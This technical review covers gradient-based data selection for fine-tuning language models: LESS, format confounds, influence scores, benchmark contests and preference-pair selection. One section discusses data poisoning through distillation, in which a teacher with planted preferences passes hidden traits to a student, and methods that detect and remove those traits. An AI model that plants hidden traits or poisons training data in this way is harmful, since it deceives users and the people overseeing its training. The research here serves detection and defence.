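A score that prefers examples in the query's format may still predict the query loss correctly, because learning the format can itself lower that loss. Suppose a model gives each of four option letters a probability of 0.1 and spreads the other 0.6 over tokens that aren't valid answers, so its loss on the question is 2.30. If it learns to always answer with a letter, each letter gets 0.25 and the loss falls to 1.39, although the model is still guessing. Learning enough about the subject to give the correct letter a probability of 0.5 would lower the loss by only a further 0.69.

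A gradient score could thus correctly identify format-matched examples as the ones that lower the query loss most, even if the claim about reasoning skills is wrong. This is probably not the whole explanation, since the ordering also held in instruction-tuned models, which have already been trained on such formats. Kim and colleagues concede that format-matched data often raises benchmark scores. They dispute the interpretation of LESS but not its measured gains, and warn that the gains may not carry over to a pool where format and subject are no longer correlated.

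#### What LESS selected

Kim and colleagues also sorted the data that Xia and colleagues published as LESS's selections. None of the three target benchmarks was in the pool, yet the selection for each target had a larger share of examples in that target's answer format than the pool did. The last column is the product of the two columns before it.

| Target | Its answer format | Share of pool | Over-representation | Implied share of selection |
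|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Option letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | 3% |
| BBH | Worked reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 times | 8% |
| TyDiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | 48% |

Option letters have the largest ratio but make up only about 3 per cent of the MMLU selection, because they are the rarest format in the pool. The larger shift is towards shorter responses, as long responses fall from 68 per cent of the pool to roughly 14 per cent of the selection.

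The figure for BBH depends on which examples count as worked reasoning. The automatic classifier agreed with human labels on 27 of 30 examples, but it recognised only 6 per cent of a source that consists of worked reasoning. Counting that entire source as worked reasoning lowers the over-representation to 1.7 times and raises the implied share of the selection from 8 to about 64 per cent. BBH is a set of reasoning tasks, so examples with worked reasoning match it in both format and skill, and the two can't be separated using the published selections. The evidence against the claim about reasoning skills comes mainly from the crossed datasets.

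An earlier study by He, Xia and Henderson, which Kim and colleagues cite, also shows signs of the same confound. Matching the gradients of harmful examples selected lists, bullet points and mathematics questions.

### Rewording the query set

If gradients respond to form, rewording the query set should change which examples a method selects. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) made five versions of each query set that differed slightly in wording or layout but not in content. They selected 5 per cent of the pool with each version and measured the overlap between the selections by Jaccard similarity.

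For LESS, the similarity averaged 48 per cent on Llama-2-7B and 40 per cent on Qwen3-4B. Two selections with a similarity of 48 per cent share about 65 per cent of their examples, while two random selections would have a similarity of under 3 per cent. Some tasks were far less stable. On Qwen3-4B with GSM8K as the target, the similarity was 13 per cent, so a change that a reader would hardly notice replaced about three-quarters of the selected data.

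Their remedy, content-invariant gradient attribution (CIGA), takes gradients from a single layer, which it chooses for being both influential and stable:

1. Train the model briefly on a random 5 per cent of the pool, as LESS does.
2. For each layer, compute the average length of the Adam steps for the query examples, and how much the steps vary between versions of the same example.
3. Standardize both quantities across layers and choose the layer with the highest value of length minus 0.7 times variation.
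4. Rank the candidates by gradient similarity at that layer, and separately by the similarity of their text to the query set according to an embedding model.
5. Combine the two rankings.

In step 3, a layer whose length is one standard deviation above average and whose variation is 1.5 standard deviations above average scores 1 − 1.05 = −0.05. A layer whose length is half a standard deviation above average and whose variation is half a standard deviation below scores 0.85, so it is chosen over the first. The chosen layers were always near the middle of the network, between 12 and 16 of 32 in Llama and between 18 and 23 of 36 in Qwen.

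The combined score of a candidate with ranks $R_{\text{grad}}$ and $R_{\text{text}}$ is

$$\frac{1-\beta}{r+R_{\text{grad}}} + \frac{\beta}{r+R_{\text{text}}}$$

where $r$ is a constant that limits the advantage of the very top ranks. The weight $\beta$ on the text ranking differs between tasks. It grows when rewording an example changes its gradient a lot compared with the differences between examples. It shrinks when the best text matches are already very close to the query set, since leaning on them would make the selection too uniform.

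CIGA raised the average similarity to 58 per cent on Llama and 49 per cent on Qwen, and models trained on its selections were also slightly better than those trained on random data. Most of the gain in stability came from the choice of layer. Without the text ranking, the averages were still 56 and 47 per cent. This fits Hinterleitner and colleagues' earlier finding that some layers mainly add noise. For TyDiQA on Qwen, however, the similarity was lower with CIGA (50 per cent) than with LESS (63 per cent).

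Stability is a weak test by itself, because a ranking that didn't depend on the query set would be perfectly stable. The rewordings were also much milder than a change from option letters to JSON. Gu and colleagues reduced one kind of sensitivity to form, but it is not yet clear whether a middle layer would align two versions of the same task in different format classes.

### Filtering a property out of the corpus

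Alignment between datasets doesn't reveal which examples taught a model what it knows. Sindlinger and colleagues built a test in which they could check this by retraining:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and find all the training sentences that have it.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without those sentences. Keep only the queries that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
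3. Score the training sentences for their influence on these queries, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

The second step matters because a model may learn a construction from sentences that don't contain it. If the filtered model still gets a query right, the sentences with the construction weren't necessary, so if a method misses them, its result isn't necessarily wrong.

They trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens and scored a sample of five million sentences. The four grammatical properties were:

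- "there" with a quantifier, as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars"
- reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" but not "The boy hurt herself"
- wh-islands, a restriction on how questions are formed
- negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation

A separate test used facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. For each fact, the researchers filtered out sentences that mention both entities, and sentences that mention only one if that entity wasn't too common.

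In the two largest models, filtering reduced accuracy to chance or below for every grammatical property except "there" with a quantifier. For negative polarity items at 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy fell from 86 to 54 per cent. Facts were harder to isolate. The full models had learned about 110 facts supported by the main corpus and about 660 supported by Wikipedia, but the filtered models lost only 52 and 261 of these, respectively. Filtering also created some correct answers. For example, without "Warsaw" in the data, the model had one fewer wrong capital to give instead of Prague.

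#### The influence contrast

A sentence about boys may influence "The boy hurt himself" without having anything to do with reflexives. To remove such effects, Sindlinger and colleagues scored each training sentence $z$ against a correct sentence $s^+$ and an incorrect one $s^-$ that differs from it only in the property, and took the difference:

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, s^+) - I(z, s^-)$$

Suppose a training sentence about boys scores 0.30 for "The boy hurt himself" and 0.29 for "The boy hurt herself", while another containing "himself" scores 0.20 and 0.05. Ranking by contrast, the difference between the two scores, puts the second training sentence first (0.15 versus 0.01), even though the first scores higher for the correct sentence.

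Without normalization, the contrast equals $(g_{s^+} - g_{s^-})^\top H^{-1} g_z$. This is the preference-pair construction again, since the query side is the difference between the gradients of two alternatives. The contrast is often unavailable because ordinary queries don't come with a matching wrong answer. Preference data includes one for every prompt, but the two responses usually differ by much more than a single word.

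Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results to ranking by the contrast for "there", wh-islands and facts, but not for reflexives and negative polarity items.

#### What the scores recovered

For the largest models, the best precision among the three influence methods varied widely by property. The baseline was BM25, a standard keyword search that scores texts higher for shared words, especially rare ones. The researchers applied the same contrast to BM25's scores.

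| Property | Best share of top ten with the property | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | 86% | Lower |
| Wh-islands | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Negative polarity items | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, main corpus | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

Keyword search is perfect on reflexives because the correct and incorrect sentences differ in a word it can look up, such as "himself". On facts, the contrast puts it at a disadvantage, because subtracting the scores for "Paris is in Germany" from those for "Paris is in France" cancels "Paris" and leaves a search for "France", which can't favour sentences that mention both Paris and France. Keyword search did much better on facts when it ranked by the correct sentence alone, so the table doesn't prove that gradients are better at finding the source of a fact.

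Among the influence methods, K-FAC was best on all four grammatical properties, and TrackStar was best on facts, with K-FAC a close second. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. However, it used only the final checkpoint, and summing over several checkpoints might have improved its results. All three methods used compressed gradients, and each model size had a single training run.

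A broader check compared the average contrast of sentences with the property to that of the rest of the corpus. Sentences with the property had a higher average in most combinations of property, method and model size. The exceptions were negative polarity items under plain similarity, and reflexives under both plain similarity and K-FAC. K-FAC could therefore rank some relevant reflexive sentences at the top without giving reflexive sentences a higher contrast on average.

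### Misses that turn out to be evidence

Many of the top-ranked sentences without the property were still related to it. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. For facts, 66 per cent of K-FAC's top ten in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22 per cent and overlap with these groups. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to the normalization, because dividing by the gradient's length gives more weight to a single name in a very short text. The cosine, which LESS adopted to stop short responses from dominating, can therefore also favour short texts.

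Retraining can test whether a related sentence really helped. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, did this for 15 grammatical phenomena, using models with 67 million parameters and about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each phenomenon, they ranked the sentences by influence with EK-FAC, used hand-written rules to filter out those containing the construction, and selected the top 60,000 that remained. They then retrained the model without those 60,000, keeping the same starting values and data order.

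Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy on unseen test pairs more than removing 60,000 random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies. This held for all 15 phenomena in each of five models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences chosen by keyword search lowered accuracy less, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the effect. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points, so these sentences weren't simply useful for grammar in general.

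Counting how many top sentences contain the target property can therefore understate how well influence works. Sentences that the rules recognised as direct examples made up at most 34 per cent of the 60,000 highest scores for one phenomenon, and less than 19 per cent for the other 14. The filtering test would count most of the top-ranked sentences as errors, yet together they had a large effect. Some of the largest drops in accuracy were on phenomena that the models had barely learned, including one where accuracy started at 55 per cent, so these drops describe rather fragile abilities.

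In this experiment, Dai and colleagues used the query loss $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one. This is the DPO loss with $\beta = 1$ and no reference model, so it bears directly on preference data. Influence scores for this kind of query can evidently find groups of examples that matter when the model is retrained, though the candidates were ordinary sentences and not preference pairs.

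### Traits planted in a dataset

The studies so far looked for a property the researchers could name. A harder case is a dataset that teaches a trait that nobody has specified and no single example displays. This can happen in distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher's responses. The student may take on the teacher's preferences even when the responses never mention them, an effect called subliminal learning.

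Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda describe *GradDiff* in *GhostBusters* (November 2026). The method uses differences between gradients to identify such a trait when it isn't specified in advance. They tested it on datasets from earlier work on an attack called Phantom Transfer, which come in poisoned and clean versions. According to Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary, a teacher model with a planted liking for Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom wrote the poisoned responses, each of which had a clean counterpart. Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student.

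GradDiff returned labels for US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. All four are in the right area, but "US politics" is broader than "Reagan". A rival method based on the model's internal activations gave labels less clearly connected to the planted entities. The researchers call the test unrealistically favourable, and an auditor with a suspicious dataset would seldom have a clean counterpart for every response.

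*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests why gradients can succeed where activations fail. It examined lists of numbers written by a model that had been steered towards liking a particular animal. Activations on these lists showed no sign of the animal. The gradients did line up with the direction for the animal's trait, more clearly in Gemma than in Llama. But the alignment was too weak to identify the animal without knowing that direction beforehand, so confirming a suspected trait is much easier than discovering an unknown one.

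Averaging updates may strengthen such a weak signal. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) considers updates from several datasets that the same teacher produced. If the trait affects every update in much the same way while the effects of the tasks vary, the task effects partly cancel in the average and the trait's effect remains. The theory assumes that no ability is as consistent across the datasets as the trait. A shared answer format would also be consistent, so the average might recover the format unless the datasets differ in form as well as in task.

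Weak alignment can also add up over a training run. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), a small student network learned to classify handwritten digits from teacher outputs that weren't about digits. Its accuracy averaged 55 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The cosine between its training gradient and the gradient for classifying digits averaged only 0.0075, but it was positive on 78 per cent of the steps. Kim and colleagues treat alignments within 0.02 of zero as no alignment. Their corrected averages aren't directly comparable with these cosines, but the digit experiment is a reason not to assume that near-zero alignment between two tasks means training on one won't help with the other.

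When the trait is known, the dataset also allows a test of which responses carry it. Barlark reports that the poisoned student mentioned the planted entity 63 per cent of the time. The researchers replaced 1 per cent of the poisoned responses with their clean twins and trained again:

| How they chose the responses to replace | Mention rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| At random | 61% |
| A language model's judgement of the text | 54% |
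| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic, their new method | 31% |

MAGIC, which follows each example's effect through the whole training run, found examples carrying the trait that a reader would mostly have missed. The methods differed even more in the reverse test, where the researchers started with clean data and replaced half of the responses with poisoned ones. SwapMagic's choices produced a mention rate of 66 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for MAGIC's and zero for random ones. MAGIC was good at choosing which responses to remove from a poisoned dataset but poor at choosing which to add to a clean one.

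## Contests in supervised fine-tuning

In contests between selection methods, gradient scores have to beat random choice, text embeddings and hidden states, all of which take less computation.

### The claim that 5 per cent is enough

When LESS appeared in 2024, its most striking claim was that training on 5 per cent of a pool could match or beat training on all of it. Xia and colleagues tested this on three base models:

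| Model and task | No fine-tuning | Random 5% | LESS 5% | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 45.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, TyDiQA | 46.4 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, BBH | 38.3 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 |
| Llama-2-13B, MMLU | 55.3 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, TyDiQA | 53.1 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.3 |
| Llama-2-13B, BBH | 46.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 62.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
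| Mistral-7B, TyDiQA | 49.6 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
| Mistral-7B, BBH | 54.9 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine rows, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat training on the whole pool in five. Xia and colleagues suspect that some examples in the pool are irrelevant or harmful for a particular task. The pool can also contain many more useful examples than fit in a 5 per cent budget. On GSM8K, the model trained on the LESS selection scored 21.0 and the model trained on the whole pool scored 30.5, because the pool included many worked problems of the same kind.

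On MMLU, both of the stronger models scored higher before fine-tuning than after training on the LESS selection, so LESS only limited the drop in performance.

The baselines in this first comparison were weak. Keyword search came closest, scoring 1.7 to 3.5 points below LESS on Llama-2-7B. A method that compared the hidden state of each example's last token did worse than random selection on all three tasks. Its successor, RDS+, uses a weighted average of all the tokens' hidden states, with more weight on later tokens, and has been much harder to outperform.

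### Gradients, hidden states and embeddings at five budgets

Earlier papers had often changed both the features and the selection rule, so either could explain an improvement. Nayak and colleagues kept the rule fixed and compared LESS gradients, RDS+, a sentence encoder and random choice. From a pool of about 198,000 examples, they selected subsets of 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000, and trained Llama-2-7B three times in each setting. The tasks were BBH, GSM8K, TyDiQA, MMLU-Pro and Codex, a set of Python programming problems.

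LESS gave the lowest query loss on every task and at every budget, which fits the earlier tests on bands of data. The other two methods sometimes gave a higher query loss than random choice. LESS also had the best downstream scores on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, but RDS+ was best on GSM8K, and random choice was competitive on Codex at the larger budgets.

The win on MMLU-Pro is the least secure, because the scores depended mainly on answer format. Zhang and colleagues used worked examples in their LESSER evaluation to avoid this problem. On each of four base models, LESS, LESSER, RDS+ and random choice scored within 1.3 points of one another at budgets of 5,000 and 10,000.

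The ranking also changed when Nayak and colleagues repeated the comparison with 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a newer collection with more mathematics, code and multilingual data. RDS+ and the sentence encoder now often matched or beat LESS on BBH, Codex and GSM8K, and LESS kept a consistent lead only on TyDiQA. TyDiQA is scored by word overlap with a short reference answer, so a model can score higher just by learning to answer briefly. The format confound could plausibly explain part of LESS's lead.

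Some newer models did not improve with any selection of data. Qwen3-4B scored higher on MMLU-Pro without fine-tuning than after training on any of the selected data. Nayak and colleagues suggest that the model had nothing more to learn from the pool, or that test questions had leaked into the model's pretraining data.

#### Why the advantage shrinks

The lead over random choice was usually largest at small budgets. Nayak and colleagues prove an upper bound on this lead, under assumptions such as a strongly convex training loss, which neural networks don't satisfy. The bound's leading budget-dependent term falls as $B^{-1/d}$, where $B$ is the budget and $d$ is the number of dimensions of the features. With the 8,192 dimensions that LESS uses, raising the budget from 500 to 10,000 lowers this term by less than 0.04 per cent. The bound therefore explains the observed decline only if the features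 vary in far fewer directions, which Nayak and colleagues consider possible.

A simpler explanation is that good examples run out. As the selected subset grows, it has to include lower-ranked examples. A random subset gains more top-ranked examples as it grows, with about 25 from the top 5% of any ranking in a random 500 and about 500 in a random 10,000. Once the budget equals the pool, the selected and random subsets are identical.

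### The rule that turns scores into a subset

A method that scores each candidate against each query example needs a rule for combining those scores. The original rule in LESS ranks candidates by their highest score on any query, which Nayak and colleagues call doubly greedy. Round-robin selection instead cycles through the queries, adding the most similar remaining candidate for each one.

Suppose candidates A and B have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the first query and each have 0.1 to the second, while C has 0.2 to the first and 0.4 to the second. With a budget of two, the doubly greedy rule takes A and B, which leaves the second query without a useful example. Round-robin takes A for the first query and C for the second.

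Optimal transport gives each query an equal amount of mass and moves it to the candidates with the smallest total penalty, where less similar candidates carry a larger penalty. The candidates that receive the most mass form the subset. With the settings in the version Nayak and colleagues propose, each query's mass is divided almost independently of the others, and a candidate whose cosine is 0.02 higher gets about 2.7 times as much. Mass adds up across queries, so a candidate can be selected for being fairly similar to several of them. A related rule, KNN-KDE, addresses duplicates by giving less mass to candidates with many near copies in the pool.

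When all the selection rules used LESS gradients as features, round-robin gave the best downstream scores at small budgets, and the two transport rules did better at large ones. The doubly greedy rule did worse than the others on three of the five tasks. LESS's selection rule, rather than its gradients, may therefore account for part of its deficit in some contests. However, no rule was consistently best when the pool was Dolci Instruct.

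The rule made a much larger difference in the CDIS experiments of Su and colleagues, where quotas by source and prompt length replaced the all-mathematics selection:

| Selection of 1,000 examples | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| Highest influence scores | 26.3 |
| Random, with the same prompt lengths as the row above | 32.3 |
| Random | 38.9 |
| Highest influence scores within quotas | 55.3 |

A random sample from this pool nearly meets the quotas, because half of the pool is mathematics and the length groups are equally large. Most of the 16.4-point gain over random choice must therefore come from the influence ranking within each group. Both quotas were necessary. On a subset of 200 test questions, the score was 10.0 with length quotas alone, 41.0 with source quotas alone and 65.5 with both.

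These scores are low for Qwen3-4B, which reached about 80 on GSM8K in the LESSER experiments even with randomly chosen training data. Su and colleagues attribute the low scores to chat-formatted training examples and strict scoring with a limit of 256 generated tokens. Some of the gain may therefore come from preserving what the model could already do.

### Sixty comparisons

The LESSER grid covers four base models, five tasks and budgets of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000. For most of the grid, Zhang and colleagues added their own runs to the results that Nayak and colleagues had released. Across the 60 combinations, LESSER's score differed on average by 1.3 points from LESS's, by 2.2 from RDS+'s and by 2.6 from that of random choice.

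All three figures are absolute differences, so they count losses as well as wins. One unusual result accounts for more than a quarter of the 2.6. OLMo3-7B scored 28.7 on GSM8K after training on 5,000 random examples, compared with 73 to 76 after training on the targeted selections. Without that model and task pair, the average difference from random choice is 1.9. The low score suggests that targeted selection can make a bad outcome less likely, but it occurred with only one model on one task.

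Signed averages are more useful for deciding whether to select. Leaving out OLMo3-7B on GSM8K, the published scores give these average leads over random choice, in points:

| Budget | LESS | LESSER | RDS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.2 | about 0.4 |
| 5,000 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Gradients have a clear advantage over hidden states only at the smallest budget. Results also differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On TyDiQA, LESS averaged 3.9 points above random choice, while RDS+ averaged 2.1 points below it. On Codex, LESS did worse than random choice in nine of 12 combinations, although the test has only 148 problems, so each problem is worth 0.7 points.

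Most of these leads are small compared with the noise. When Zhang and colleagues drew new random subsets for one model, its average over three runs changed by as much as 3.0 points, so a one-point lead in a single combination is weak evidence that one method is better. But LESS beat random choice in 42 of the 60 combinations and lost in 16, so its small average advantage is probably real.

### Length bias

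Ranking by dot product favours short responses because their gradients tend to have larger norms. Xia and colleagues discuss a simple model of why, in which each token's gradient is the sum of a part common to the whole response and independent noise that shrinks when averaged over more tokens. If the common part has norm 1 and the noise has norm 10, the average gradient has a norm of about 3.3 for a response of ten tokens and 1.4 for one of a hundred. Xia and colleagues doubt that the noise is independent, since the tokens in a sentence are related.

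In this model, the extra noise doesn't make short examples more useful on average, but it does spread out their dot products, so more of them reach the top of the ranking. Switching to the cosine had a large effect on Llama-2-7B:

| Target | Random: score | Dot product: score | Cosine: score | Dot product: average tokens | Cosine: average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 | 47.3 | 50.2 | 11 | 15 |
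| TyDiQA | 52.7 | 52.3 | 56.2 | 20 | 44 |
| BBH | 38.9 | 37.4 | 41.5 | 19 | 101 |

Random examples averaged 105 tokens. LESS with dot products did worse than random selection on two of the three tasks, so its success in the 2024 contest depended on the correction.

In Nayak and colleagues' contest, LESS selected shorter examples than RDS+ and the sentence encoder did for all five tasks, even with cosine similarity. Nayak and colleagues suspect that longer examples help those two methods catch up at larger budgets. When budgets are counted in examples, choosing longer ones also means training on more tokens, so these contests don't compare equal amounts of training.

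Short examples can lower scores just by being short. In the CDIS experiments, training on random examples with the same prompt lengths as the all-mathematics selection gave a score 6.6 points lower than training on ordinary random examples, about half of the all-mathematics selection's shortfall.

### Random choice in large pools

Random choice is also hard to beat when there is no particular target task. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) tested methods that score examples without an outside model, using two pools of about a million examples or more. Nearly all struggled to do significantly better than random choice. Diversity mattered more than the quality of individual examples, and filtering by token length gave a reliable improvement. The aim was to find a small subset that could represent the whole pool, so the result doesn't rule out gains from scoring examples against a query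 set.

Diddee and Ippolito reached a similar conclusion in *Chasing Random: Instruction Selection Strategies Fail to Generalize* (2025). Zhang and colleagues cite it as evidence that the gains from selection vary across datasets and budgets. The change in the ranking of targeted methods with Dolci Instruct is an example of the same problem.

Gradients can also measure general quality without a query set. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, trained five sets of LoRA matrices on GPT-2 and recorded the length of each example's gradient early and late in training. Their score is

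$$\frac{G_{\text{early}} - G_{\text{late}}}{G_{\text{early}}} \cdot \frac{1}{V_{\text{late}}}$$

where $G$ is the average gradient length over the five versions and $V$ is its variance. (They add a small constant to each denominator.) The score is high for examples that the versions learn quickly and agree on. Llama-2 models trained on the top 5 to 15 per cent matched or beat those trained on random data or on the selection of a rival filter in 19 of 24 cases, with a language model as the judge. The count includes ties, so it is weaker evidence than 19 wins would be.

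### What the same compute would buy

Contests usually hold the number of training examples equal across methods but leave out the computation needed to choose them. Zhang and colleagues counted the operations LESS needs with Llama-2-7B. Feature extraction took 97 per cent of the operations for extraction and fine-tuning combined when 10,000 examples were selected, and 99.7 per cent when 1,000 were. A fair baseline would therefore use the compute saved by skipping selection to train further on random data.

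By the same counts, extracting the features takes about 1.6 times as much compute as training on the whole pool for two epochs. Someone with a single target task could instead use that compute to train on the whole pool for three epochs. Yin and Rush (2024), whom Zhang and colleagues cite, also found that the compute needed for selection can outweigh its gains.

The LESSER grid allows a partial test. Again leaving out OLMo3-7B on GSM8K, models trained on 10,000 random examples scored 0.5 points higher on average than models trained on 1,000 examples chosen by LESS. For Llama-2-7B, the random option took about 3 per cent as much compute as LESS. LESS still did better on TyDiQA with all four models, and training on 5,000 examples chosen by LESS gave scores 0.3 points higher on average than training on 10,000 random ones.

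However, more data doesn't always produce a better model. In five of the nine cases in the 2024 contest, training on the data LESS selected beat training on the whole pool, so using the saved compute to train on the rest would have made the model worse.

One reply to the compute argument is that features can be reused. Xia and colleagues treat extraction as a one-time computation, so with ten tasks, each accounts for a tenth of it. But a model trained once on the whole pool also serves all ten tasks, so reuse alone doesn't give LESS a compute advantage, and it has to produce better specialized models to be worth using.

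Another reply is that features can be computed with less compute, as with stale gradients or Train on Validation. Extracting features for LESSER takes about as much compute as training for two epochs on 33,000 random examples, far fewer than the whole pool contains. Small proxy models reduce the compute further. Nayak and colleagues selected data for Llama-2-7B using gradients from two SmolLM models, each with 135 million parameters, about a fiftieth of Llama's size. Both matched or beat random selection on all five tasks. But Pythia-160M did no better than random on several of them, and Nayak and colleagues found no clear rule for choosing a good proxy.

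The argument for selection is strongest when the final model is much larger than the one used to compute the gradients. In the 2024 contest, Llama-2-13B averaged 54.0 over the three tasks when trained on data selected using Llama-2-7B's gradients, and 53.1 when trained on data selected using its own. For a final model with 70 billion parameters, extracting LESS features with the 7-billion-parameter model would take about a sixth as much compute as training the final model for two epochs on the whole pool.

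## Contests on preference data: influence against reward gaps

The reward gap is the main alternative to gradient scores for selecting preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues compared the two in detail. In their first experiment, the pairs with the highest influence scores were not the best to train on.

### Training on each third of the pairs

The researchers took 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 query pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot responses scored by GPT-4. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, on the training pairs with DPO for five epochs. After each epoch, they computed every training pair's influence score, using the identity matrix in place of the Hessian. They then split the pairs into thirds by score and continued training from that checkpoint on each third separately.

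| Third, by influence score | DPO loss on test pairs | Average implicit gap on test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Rose | Fell below zero |
| Middle | Fell steadily | Grew |
| Highest | Fell, then rose | Grew |

Both models showed this pattern. It also appeared when the researchers used overlapping groups that each held 60 per cent of the pairs.

The result for the highest third is possible because the average gap and the average loss can rise together, even though a wider gap on any one pair always means a lower loss on that pair. Take two test pairs that both have a gap of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.47. If training moves one gap to 4 and the other to −1, the average gap grows to 1.5, but the average loss rises to 0.67. Zhang and colleagues interpret the result as overfitting to a narrow group of pairs. They therefore propose the truncated influence function, which keeps a pair only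 if its influence score lies between a lower and an upper percentile.

### Why the highest scores were not best

They blame an unreliable query set. In their supporting calculation, noise in the query gradient lowers the correlation between measured and true influence, which makes the top of the ranking less reliable.

That isn't enough to make the middle better than the top. If measured and true scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the top third by measured score has an average true score 0.55 standard deviations above the mean, while the middle third's average equals the mean. The top third stays ahead at any positive correlation. The test pairs also came from the same dataset as the query pairs, and GPT-4 judged both. If GPT-4 has a bias, it affects both sets alike and can't explain why high-scoring pairs did worse on the test set.

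The known limits of the one-step score offer a simpler explanation. Training on the highest third did lower the test loss at first, which is all the score predicts. Pairs whose gradients align strongly with one query direction also tend to resemble one another, so later steps repeat much the same update and may overshoot.

Gradient length probably matters too. The score is a dot product, so pairs with long gradient differences tend to rank near the top or bottom, and the omitted second-order error grows with the square of that length. The middle third includes pairs the model has already learned, whose DPO weight is close to zero, so training on it is a little like training with a lower learning rate. A run on the highest third with smaller or fewer steps would show how much of the difference comes from the size of the updates and how much from the data.

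### Two substitutes and what they save

Influence scores were slow to compute, so Zhang and colleagues looked for substitutes that need only forward passes. They tested the loss difference and the implicit reward gap. The loss difference correlated with influence at up to 0.77 (on Qwen3-0.6B), and the implicit reward gap at up to 0.67 (on Llama-3.2-1B). The final method keeps the pairs in the middle range of both scores.

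Computing exact influence for 5,000 candidates with Llama-3.2-1B took almost ten hours on one H100 GPU, while the forward passes for the two substitutes took five minutes. The five minutes exclude training an auxiliary model on the query set, which the loss difference requires. The ten hours also seem to be due more to the implementation than to gradients themselves. Each candidate took 4.35 seconds, but a forward pass took about 0.03 seconds and a backward pass normally takes only about twice that, so faster code might remove much of the difference.

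After one epoch, the combined method's selection had an overlap with the exact truncated selection of 0.78 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama, compared with 0.67 to 0.70 for either substitute alone. Overlap here is the number of shared pairs divided by the size of the smaller selection. For comparison, two unrelated selections that each keep 60 per cent of the pairs would have an overlap of 0.6.

### Why gaps and influence rise together

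In this data, influence rose with the implicit gap even though a pair's DPO weight falls as its gap grows. The alignment of the pair's gradient difference with the query direction must therefore have risen faster than the weight fell, so direction mattered more than weight. This counts against the argument for choosing pairs with small gaps, which considers only the weight.

Wrong labels could produce part of the correlation, because they reverse the sign of both the gap and the alignment. A pool with many mislabelled pairs would show a strong correlation even if the size of the gap were unrelated to usefulness among correctly labelled pairs.

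Another part probably arises because the models had already trained on the pairs they scored. Suppose that training starts from the reference model, where every weight is one half, and takes one small gradient step on each of $n$ pairs. To first order, the gap of pair $p$ is then

$$z_p \approx \frac{\eta\beta^2}{2}\sum_{r=1}^{n} d_p^\top d_r = \frac{n\,\eta\beta^2}{2}\; d_p^\top\, \bar d_{\text{train}}$$

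where $\bar d_{\text{train}}$ is the average gradient difference of the training pairs. The gap therefore measures how well the pair aligns with the rest of the training data. Since the query pairs came from the same dataset, their average gradient difference should point in nearly the same direction, and the gap becomes an estimate of influence almost by construction.

This relation weakens in later epochs, when training gives most weight to pairs that the model hasn't fitted yet. The gaps of those pairs then grow mainly through their own gradients, whether or not those gradients agree with the query set. Consistent with this, the correlation between gap and influence for Llama had dropped to 0.06 by the fifth epoch, while the loss difference, which depends on the query set, remained better correlated with influence. The earlier correlation of 0.67 therefore gives little reason to expect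 gaps to work for a query set that represents one narrow behaviour, because the average gradient of a general pool would then point in a different direction from the query set's.

### Influence against external judges

For the main contest, Zhang and colleagues split UltraFeedback into 48,908 training pairs and 12,227 query pairs. They trained five models, with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, using both DPO and SLiC, a loss that ignores a pair once its gap exceeds a fixed margin. A language model then compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training.

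Two of the competing methods ranked pairs by reward gap, one using GPT-4's scores and the other using rewards from an external reward model. Both kept as many pairs as the combined method did. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts, after DPO.

| Model | All pairs | Random subset | GPT-4 score gap | Reward-model gap | Loss difference and implicit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
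| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.4 | 75.9 | 81.1 | 83.8 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.9 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 69.4 | 71.5 |
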